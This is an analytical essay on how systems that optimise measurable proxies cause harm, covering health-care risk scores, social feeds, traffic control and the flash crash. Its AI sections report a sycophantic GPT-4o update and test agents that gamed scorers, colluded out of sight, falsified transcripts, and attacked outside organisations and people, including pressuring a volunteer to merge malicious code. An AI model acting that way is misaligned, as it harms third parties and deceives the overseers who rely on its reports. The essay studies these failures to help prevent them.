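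Suppose human drivers would cause 100 injury crashes over some distance, and a driverless fleet causes 20. Four of the fleet's crashes happen because its cars save a few seconds by accelerating towards people who are still in a crosswalk. The fleet has 80 percent fewer injury crashes than the human drivers, but slowing down would prevent four more. To find out whether the time saved justifies those four crashes, the company has to compare its cars with the same cars driving more cautiously, rather than with human drivers, and include any new rear-end crashes and delays that the caution causes.

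An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers and other drivers may get most of the benefit from a car that brakes well and is never driven drunk, while a rule that saves time at crosswalks or school buses adds danger for people outside the car. Crash statistics also omit illegal passes in which nobody is hit. Austin's school district found its cases because its buses carry cameras that record cars that pass them.

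## Does the same thing happen outside traffic?

Hospitals, social networks and chatbot companies also score their software on things easier to measure than the results they want. Their records can be more revealing than those of a road junction. A hospital, for example, can compare thousands of patients' scores with how ill those patients turned out to be.

### Health-care costs as a stand-in for illness

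Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their care. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, the programmes have limited capacity, so health systems need to find the patients who would benefit most. Commercial software does much of this sorting. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

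*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools. The researchers had its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was built to predict, which outsiders seldom get. The software uses one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict the total cost of that patient's care in the next year. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 percent for the programme and asked doctors to consider it for the rest of the top 45 percent.

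The goal was to find the people who most needed care, and the proxy was how much their care would cost. Cost seemed a reasonable proxy because sick people usually use more care, insurers record every bill, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. But care also costs less when people can't get to a doctor, can't take time off work or don't trust the health system. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients.

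Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients treated between 2013 and 2015. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same score.

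The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

Checking the software against its objective would have revealed almost none of this. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059, so the predictions were about equally good for both groups. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, cost would have passed a conventional validity test for the same reason. Better predictions would not have helped either, because unequal access to care affects the spending being predicted.

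### What changing the target achieved

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each predictor put in the top 3 percent.

| Trained to predict | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
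| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The patients identified by the chronic-conditions predictor account for about 27 percent less spending and 41 percent more illness than those identified by the total-cost predictor. A health system that mainly wanted to find expensive patients might knowingly choose the total-cost predictor. But a manager could easily have chosen it without realizing there was a choice, because the industry judged its tools by how well they predicted cost. The Society of Actuaries used that standard when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

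The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national records of about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to test a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. This test used stored records, so it does not show that any patient received better care. The researchers hoped that the manufacturer would later put an improved version into use.

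The new target, a count of known illnesses, is also a proxy. People who seldom see a doctor get fewer diagnoses, so the count probably still understates the needs of people with poor access to care.

Doctors could correct the scores but changed little. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who entered the programme. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the gap between these two figures could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 percent.

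Researchers may be able to find this sort of fault without a national database. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a statistical method called AEquity on this case and reported that 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data, were enough to tell the biased target from a better one. But the method compares cost with measures of health, so someone first has to suspect that cost is the wrong target.

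### Social feeds ranked by engagement

Social networks want to show people posts they will be glad to have seen, but they mostly measure engagement, meaning what people do with a post. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

It is hard to tell whether such a ranking does harm, because someone with an angry feed may simply follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by comparing two feeds for the same person. They registered their hypotheses and analysis methods in advance, so they could not pick whichever comparison gave the most striking result.

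The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then went through all the tweets in random order and reported what emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

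Milli and colleagues reported each difference as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with newest-first feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
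| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's ranking algorithm chose angrier political tweets than people said they wanted. Users slightly preferred its choices for tweets in general, so engagement was not always a bad proxy for what they wanted. Readers also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading the ranked tweets. The researchers had predicted the opposite, reasoning that people would return more often to a feed that made them feel good. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed.

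The study covered only Twitter, at one point in time. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and people who answer questions about every tweet may react differently from people who are just scrolling.

Evidence of lasting harm is weaker. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues on the Facebook and Instagram ranking algorithms. It found no significant effect on people's hostility towards the other political party between two weeks and three months after it began. Milli and colleagues also cite studies of YouTube in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which weakens the popular claim that recommendations led them there.

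Both sets of findings can be right. A tweet may irritate someone for a minute without changing their opinion of millions of voters. The Facebook and Instagram experiment also couldn't show what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. People who write posts learn what spreads, so a ranking that favours anger may lead them to write angrier posts, which then appear in newest-first feeds as well. Neither study measured this effect, but if it occurs, a comparison of the two feeds understates the harm.

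Milli and colleagues also tested a possible fix by simulating a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 collected for that user. This feed contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement feed. But nearly all the reduction came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and users' feelings about the two groups did not change significantly.

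In a modified version, when users wanted tweets equally, the researchers chose the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. Either version might perform differently on a real platform, which has far more than 20 posts to choose from. A platform would also have to find out what its users want, and few of them answer surveys. Engagement is easier to measure because computers can record it all day, as they can vehicle delay.

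### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model that then powered ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

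OpenAI explained how this happened in a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Late in training, several reward signals rate the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

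A modest change in weights can do this. In an invented example, a user announces a reckless plan. An honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for 30 percent of the total, the honest answer wins by 6.8 to 6.2. At 40 percent, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.4. The ratings are the same in both cases, but training favours flattery once approval counts for more than 37.5 percent.

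Before OpenAI released the update, the results of its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the test and trial results, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The trial was weaker evidence than it looked. One of its measures was how often users gave a thumbs-up, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on the same ratings, so a flattering model was likely to do well. Health-care companies made a similar mistake when they judged a cost predictor by how well it predicted cost.

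Two of the errors described for the junction may have occurred here. The weights changed, and the ratings covered too short a period. In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user might give a thumbs-up to advice to quit a job, then regret quitting a month later, when the rating is already in the training data.

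OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the weekend and by Sunday had changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about a day. Withdrawing the update removed the immediate problem but didn't show how to train on user ratings safely. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

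All of this rests on OpenAI's own early assessment. OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, which included fresher data and a different way of using the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. It also gave no estimate of how many people the update harmed. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that predicting cost produced the racial gap in health care.

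### AI agents that attacked outsiders to pass a test

Language models can now work as agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. In July 2026, during two sets of cybersecurity tests, agents attacked people and organisations outside the tests, although nobody had asked them to.

The larger incident began with ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could do this, and used a pass from an automated scorer as the proxy. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to investigate at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

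OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Much of what they shared was about how to get a passing score on impossible tasks. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR judged that hundreds of agents attacked a real company mainly to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But after reading about ExploitGym, they assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, and they wanted to learn how to defeat that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included one.

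Tampering with the scorer would be reward hacking. The damage to Hugging Face was a side effect, because a pass counted the same whether or not it harmed outsiders.

Score-seeking does not explain everything the agents did. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do. However, the agents that recruited volunteers often looked for those with little chance of passing anyway. Agents also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, apparently to test ways of deceiving the scorer.

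METR's team worked at OpenAI for six days. It relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, although it considered those agents often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said the report mentioned every removal important to its conclusions. The team did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. Its evidence about what the agents it studied were trying to achieve is fairly strong, but it cannot show that a flawed reward during training made them pursue a passing score in this way.

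The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that staff ran 122 times with seven models. The targets were supposed to be simulated networks, but in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. A person noticed and refused. Agents also messaged real people to try to get them to run harmful code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said several attempts had failed narrowly because somebody was careful.

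The agents took these actions to solve the challenge they had been set. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had also given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against misuse and not told the agents to leave real people alone.

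Nine runs in 43 is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used public messages it had left, so the runs were not independent. AISI could not tell whether or when the agents understood that the people they contacted were real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second testing organisation disclosed similar incidents on the same day.

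AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the first alert. It plans to restrict internet access, monitor tests as they happen and check that each task can be solved in the intended way.

### Which of these failures resemble the traffic lights?

The health-care software, like the controller at the hypothetical junction, did harm while working as specified. It predicted cost well, as its makers intended, but sicker patients lost places to healthier ones. Of these cases, it comes closest to trading safety for efficiency, because it used a measure of spending instead of illness to guide decisions about real people's care.

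But the software only made predictions and did not search for new ways to raise its score. The gap between cost and need existed from the start, and nothing the software did widened it, so this case involves none of the sudden failures that Pan and colleagues saw when they trained larger networks.

The GPT-4o update better illustrates how a learning system can sacrifice something its designers wanted to keep. Training changed the model's behaviour to win more approval, which made it less honest. People noticed within days, sooner than they would notice a small rise in crashes, because so many of them saw the flaws in ordinary conversation.

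How to classify social feeds depends on whose goal counts. If Twitter wanted people to spend more time on the site, its algorithm worked as intended, and the angry political tweets were a downside that the company accepted on its users' behalf. If the goal was to show people what they wanted to see, engagement was a fair proxy for their preferences except on political tweets, where it was a poor one.

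The agents resemble the traffic lights in that their score for passing a test gave no weight to Hugging Face or to volunteers on a software project, just as a score that covers only the main road gives no weight to people on the side street. Ordinary malfunctions also contributed, including impossible tasks, wrong instructions and failed isolation. The agents organised their work by sending each other messages, whereas trading and pricing algorithms can cause trouble merely by reacting to one another.

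The largest difference from the traffic case is that the agents apparently knew they were breaking the rules. METR's findings point towards what Shah and colleagues call misalignment, while AISI's are less clear because its agents may have mistaken real people for part of the exercise. A signal controller that has never received pedestrian data might improve if engineers supplied it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had the relevant information and went ahead, so telling them that the attack was not allowed might have changed little.

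## Why do complexity and autonomy make these harms hard to foresee?

OpenAI tested its flattering chatbot before releasing it, and health-care companies checked that their software predicted costs accurately, but neither check revealed the harm. A trial can only reveal harm that is common enough to occur during it, under the conditions it includes. Many harms from autonomous systems are rare, or appear only when traffic changes or other systems react.

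### How long would a trial have to last?

At the invented junction, shorter crossing times raise injury crashes from 2.0 to 2.4 a year. The earlier estimate of 215 years of records under each timing plan assumed that the city knew neither crash rate. In an easier test, the city's engineers know the old rate exactly and look only for a rise. They accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the real increase.

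If crashes happen independently, the count over n years typically varies by about the square root of its expected value. The old timings would cause about 2.0n crashes, so to keep false alarms down to 5 percent, the engineers should raise the alarm only if the count exceeds

2.0n + 1.645 × √(2.0n).

The new timings would cause about 2.4n crashes, and the count has an 80 percent chance of exceeding

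2.4n − 0.842 × √(2.4n).

The trial is long enough when these two numbers are equal, which gives

n = (1.645 × √2.0 + 0.842 × √2.4)² / 0.4² ≈ 82 years.

A city with 82 identical junctions could finish the test in one year by pooling their records. It would still expect about 33 extra injury crashes in that time, because pooling shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of crashes needed for the test. The reduction in delay, however, is clear after two days.

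A real trial might last four weeks at one junction. The chance of seeing no injury crash in that time is 86 percent under the old timings and 83 percent under the new ones, so a trial without a crash gives almost no evidence about which is safer. Drastic mistakes are easier to catch in a trial. If the new timings doubled injury crashes to 4.0 a year, about four years of records would be enough to detect the increase.

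### How many miles would a self-driving car have to drive?

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies similar calculations to self-driving cars. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet that did so would therefore have shown, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

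A real fleet will have some crashes, and then it needs many more miles. This table gives the distances for deaths, injuries and crashes.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
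| A rate 20 percent below the human one, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5 percent safer than human drivers, they would need 215 billion miles to show it. Kalra and Paddock call these figures optimistic because they treated the rates for human drivers as known, although many injuries and crashes go unreported and human driving changes over time.

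Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's December 2025 recall covered about 3,000 cars, and on the same assumptions a fleet that size would drive 275 million miles in five months and 11 billion in about 17 years. Large improvements also take far fewer miles to demonstrate. By the same formula, a fleet that halved injuries would need roughly 16 million miles to show it, which helps explain how the Waymo study could find big reductions in 56.7 million. But Waymo drove those miles in a service that was already running, while Kalra and Paddock asked what test drives in real traffic could prove before a company released its cars to the public.

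Safety engineers discussed the estimate on a mailing list. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will keep crashes from becoming fatal whoever is driving. He read a figure of about 1 million miles from the RAND graph, which is 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

That figure assumes a test with no crashes. A fleet that crashes half as often as human drivers would have only about a 22 percent chance of driving the 1.6 million miles in the table without a reported crash, so most fleets that safe would fail the test. Crash counts are also only an indirect measure of deaths. In the Park City simulation, rear-end conflicts and total conflicts fell, but the more dangerous crossing conflicts rose.

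Thomas (2016), replying to Bishop, added that the cars would have to drive in the same range of conditions as human drivers, and as often. A million miles on dry suburban roads would provide little evidence of how they perform on icy ones.

Another message to the list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, came from a researcher who had reworked the problem with colleagues. They object that Kalra and Paddock considered only a car's mileage, although no company would build a car without taking precautions that give some confidence in its safety beforehand. They ask instead how much the driving adds to that confidence. This seems a better question, though strong claims are still hard to prove. The same approach applies to the junction, where an engineer who knows how fast people walk can tell that a crossing time is too short without waiting 82 years for the crash records.

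### When traffic no longer looks like the training data

Thomas's condition is harder to meet for a system that learns, because its policy depends on the traffic it learned from. Machine-learning researchers use the term *distribution shift* for a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which it is used.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained two controllers to run the signals at a simulated four-way junction, rewarding both only for reducing vehicle delay. One was trained on a single traffic pattern (A) and the other on three (A, B and C). The researchers then compared both with conventional lights that respond to waiting vehicles, using settings optimised for each test pattern.

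On pattern A, both controllers reduced average delay by 11 to 32 percent, depending on the direction of travel. Neither had trained on pattern D, which differed from A by 0.60 on a scale where 0 means identical. On D, the controller trained only on A caused longer delays than the conventional lights for eastbound drivers going straight or turning left. The one trained on three patterns still beat the conventional lights in most directions. On pattern E, which differed from A by only 0.22, both controllers did well in most directions.

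Varied training clearly helped, although the controller took about 1,250 simulated hours to stabilize instead of 500. But varied training also made the test easier, since D differed from B by only 0.35. The result doesn't show how the better controller would handle traffic unlike anything in its training, such as an evacuation.

Some drivers did slightly worse even under the better controller, and a city that looked only at average delay would miss this. On pattern D, the northbound and southbound left turns carried only 60 vehicles an hour each, and those drivers waited a little longer than under conventional lights. Kwesiga and colleagues explain that a controller that minimises total delay may give low priority to movements with few vehicles.

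The simulation had no pedestrians and did not measure crashes, so it tested the controllers' efficiency but not their safety. Both controllers had to respect fixed minimum green and clearance times, so a poor choice in unfamiliar traffic could waste time but could not cut those intervals short. The invented controller could change its crossing and clearance times, so unfamiliar traffic might lead it to make a dangerous choice as well as a slow one.

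A system's capability can change too. Pan and colleagues found that as networks grew larger, they could abruptly start blocking the ramp, so testing a small version may reveal little about how a larger one will behave.

### How interacting programs caused the flash crash

Testing a system alone can also miss harm that depends on how others respond to it. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. Staff at two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

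The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when traders were already nervous, a fund company started selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program designed to sell contracts at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

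The program followed a seemingly cautious rule that limited its sales to a share of trading volume, so it sold faster when volume rose. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, increased the volume by buying many of the program's contracts and quickly reselling them. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post on the official findings, identifies this loop as the cause of the crash.

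An invented calculation shows how much the loop depends on other traders. Suppose they trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times. If total volume in one minute is V, the program sells 0.09V in the next, and the new volume is

10,000 + 0.09 × k × V.

When k is 1, volume settles at about 11,000 contracts a minute, of which the program sells about 990. When k is 10, volume settles at 100,000 and the program sells 9,000. When k is 12, volume never settles, and the same program keeps selling faster until it runs out of contracts. Someone who tested the program on records of past trading would see only something like the harmless first case, because its sales can't change the volume in those records.

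In effect, the fund used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb. Volume is probably a good guide to this on an ordinary day, but it wasn't during the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders at one point traded 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the regulators themselves warned that heavy trading does not mean there are enough buyers.

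By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, and orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their morning level. The price had dropped about 5 percent in five minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades until it found a new opening price. CME Group, which runs the exchange, told investigators that the price then rose more than 40 points, or about 4 percent, in three minutes.

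The recovery came soon after the pause, which suggests that the pause helped, though one event isn't enough to prove it. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. It had contributed to the collapse, but it did little visible damage a few minutes later because there were buyers again.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners, explains in his statement *Crash Cart* that traders who exploit price differences between markets had spread the disruption from one to another. He concludes that there was no single culprit. The exchange also objected to blaming the fund, which had accounted for less than 5 percent of the contracts sold in the three and a half minutes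 before the low.

Detailed trading records support the view that the crash did not require unusual behaviour by the fastest traders. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling had the same relationship to prices during the crash as on the previous three days. But high-frequency traders and slower intermediaries together never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The slower intermediaries did change their behaviour as prices fell. An early version of this research informed the official findings, so the two accounts are not independent.

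### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Interaction can also cause harm slowly, without a visible crisis. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had learning programs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Each program repeatedly chose a price, updated its estimate of the long-term profit from each choice, and increasingly favored the choices that had earned the most.

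The programs consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. If one firm cut its price, the others responded with a period of low prices that made the cut unprofitable, then gradually raised them again. The result held when the researchers changed the number of firms, gave them different costs or made conditions less certain.

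A company that tested its program against rivals with fixed prices would never see this, because a rival that doesn't react can't punish anyone. The experiment shows that harm can come from programs that each pursue an ordinary objective, in this case profit. It doesn't show how often real shops' software behaves this way, because real markets have more products, customers who shop around and managers who change the software.

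A city could create a similar loop by accident. Adaptive traffic lights give more green time to busy roads, and navigation apps send drivers to roads that have become faster. Each could reinforce the other until a street carried far more traffic than anyone had planned, even though engineers had tested the lights and developers had tested the app without finding a problem.

### Speed, scale and nobody to refuse

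Autonomy can make such harms worse because the system acts quickly, acts at scale, or acts without a person who might have refused. Each of these problems needs a different remedy. For example, slowing a system down won't help if the problem is that nobody is checking it.

Speed matters when the damage is done before anyone can understand what is happening. WatersTechnology points out that the fund could have had a person manage its sale but chose a program that finished within 20 minutes. A trader who had to approve each batch would have had a chance to notice the collapsing price. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 seconds of the crash, but that was still too late to keep the car from moving. Speed hardly matters at the invented junction, because although the controller can change its timings overnight, the extra crashes build up over years.

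When one system controls many sites, it can repeat the same mistake at all of them. An engineer who sets a bad crossing time by hand endangers people at one junction, but a shared controller that makes the same choice at 1,000 junctions causes 400 extra injury crashes a year. The larger number of junctions also provides more evidence, so a city that pooled the records from all of them could detect the rise in about a month.

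That advantage disappears if the harm affects only some of the junctions. Suppose the new timings are dangerous at just 50 junctions, perhaps those near care homes where people walk slowly. The average rise across the city would then be only 0.02 crashes per junction, and the same test would take about 31 years. Testing those 50 junctions separately would take less than two years, but someone would first have to suspect that slow walkers were at risk.

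The absence of a person matters most when a harmful action would look wrong to almost anyone, like halving the crossing time outside a school. In the UK tests of AI agents, a volunteer noticed malicious code and refused to approve it. Yu and colleagues write that human operators have traditionally been central to handling hazards, and that people usually consider fully automated systems less able to cope with unexpected circumstances.

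They also point out that people get tired, distracted or drunk, and that sharing control between a person and a machine creates its own hazards. A person who is able to refuse may not do so. Doctors could overrule the health-care software but changed little, and Uber's operator was looking at her phone. Autonomy removes the chance that a person will refuse, and the value of that chance depends on what the person could see, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to say no.

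### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people design and run them. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In his account, these systems are interactively complex, so small failures combine in ways that nobody planned for and operators can't understand in time. They are also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little slack for anyone to step in.

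Perrow called these accidents normal because they come from the structure of the system, not because they are frequent. He doubted that extra safety devices would solve the problem, since each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. He also thought managers faced a dilemma, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control, and an organisation can't easily have both.

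The flash crash fits this description well. Programs reacted to one another in ways nobody had planned, linked markets spread the trouble within minutes, and a trading pause that briefly loosened the coupling came just before the recovery. The invented junction is a poor fit because its harm has a simple cause, a score that undervalues crashes, and accumulates slowly enough for people to intervene. The health-care software is also a poor fit, since it undercounted the needs of Black patients for years because of one badly chosen target. Perrow's theory gives no reason to think that harms like these two are inevitable.

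Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, questioned whether accidents were inevitable even in the systems Perrow had in mind. From the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which they called high-reliability organisations because remarkably few serious accidents happened there despite the dangerous work. These organisations trained constantly, had people check one another's work and encouraged staff to report small errors. In busy moments, whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank. On a carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor could halt operations.

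The research shows that organisation can make a large difference, but good safety records can't refute Perrow. If an organisation goes 30 years without a serious accident, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its accident rate is below about one every ten years. The political scientist Scott Sagan examined one such record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of alarming near misses and concluded that Perrow's account fitted them better. But Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the accident has not happened yet.

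The Berkeley findings are still useful here because they show what autonomous systems tend to lack. A carrier crew sees small errors every day and can learn from them, and anyone who sees danger can stop the work. A controller that retimes the signals at a thousand junctions overnight may make no visible errors, and a pedestrian who finds the crossing time too short has no way to stop the controller.

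### Looking for dangerous commands instead of broken parts

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticises both sides of this debate. She argues that reliability differs from safety, because a system can do harm even when every part meets its specification. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats accidents as failures to control a process safely and sets out System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method of finding such failures in advance.

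Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators, and what feedback each controller receives. For every command in the diagram, they ask how it could be unsafe. The table applies the method's four questions to the walk signal at the invented junction.

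| How could the command be unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | Pedestrians wait so long that they cross against the light |
| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | People step out while vehicles still have a green light across their path |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The walk signal comes on before the junction has emptied |
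| The controller stops it too soon or continues it too long | Traffic gets a green light while a slow walker is still in the road |

Finally, the analysts ask what could lead to each unsafe command. For the slow walker, possible causes include a controller score that counts only vehicle delay, sensors that do not detect people on the crossing, and engineers' screens that show delays but not crossing times. The analysis takes a few people an afternoon or two, requires no crash records, and finds the danger that would take 82 years of counting to confirm.

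The same questions would probably have helped in other cases. Asking when it would be dangerous for a Cruise car to pull over fairly quickly brings to mind the case of a person underneath it, and asking when the fund's program should not sell brings to mind a market without buyers.

The method gives no probabilities, so a city can't use it to decide whether a danger justifies longer journeys. It covers only what the analysts include in their diagram, and a diagram of the traffic lights alone would miss a loop involving navigation apps. It is also harder to apply to a learned policy, since nobody wrote down the reasons for its commands. Leveson and her colleagues report that analysts find more hazards with it than with older methods, which focus mainly on broken parts. That is plausible, but finding more hazards does not by itself prove that fewer people get hurt.

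### How much of this did people see coming?

If a few hours of careful questioning can reveal a danger, complexity may be partly an excuse for missing it. In some of these cases, the people in charge had little reason to be surprised, as Raji and Dobbe would expect.

The clearest examples are harms that continued after warnings. Navigation apps kept sending traffic down side streets despite years of complaints, and Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses in Austin after a software change meant to prevent it. Uber had trained its operators to expect a kind of crossing that its software could not predict.

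Other harms were foreseeable, but there is no sign that anyone in charge foresaw them. Health-care companies could have asked whether sick people who struggle to see a doctor cost less, and OpenAI could have tested for flattery after its testers expressed unease. Both are failures to check, which better methods could help with. Those methods would help much less when a company already knows about a danger and accepts it.

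In other cases, people could have predicted the kind of harm but not its form. The Chicago exchange had built its pause mechanism to stop cascades of falling prices, so it had clearly anticipated them, but without knowing that one fund's program would help set one off on a particular afternoon.

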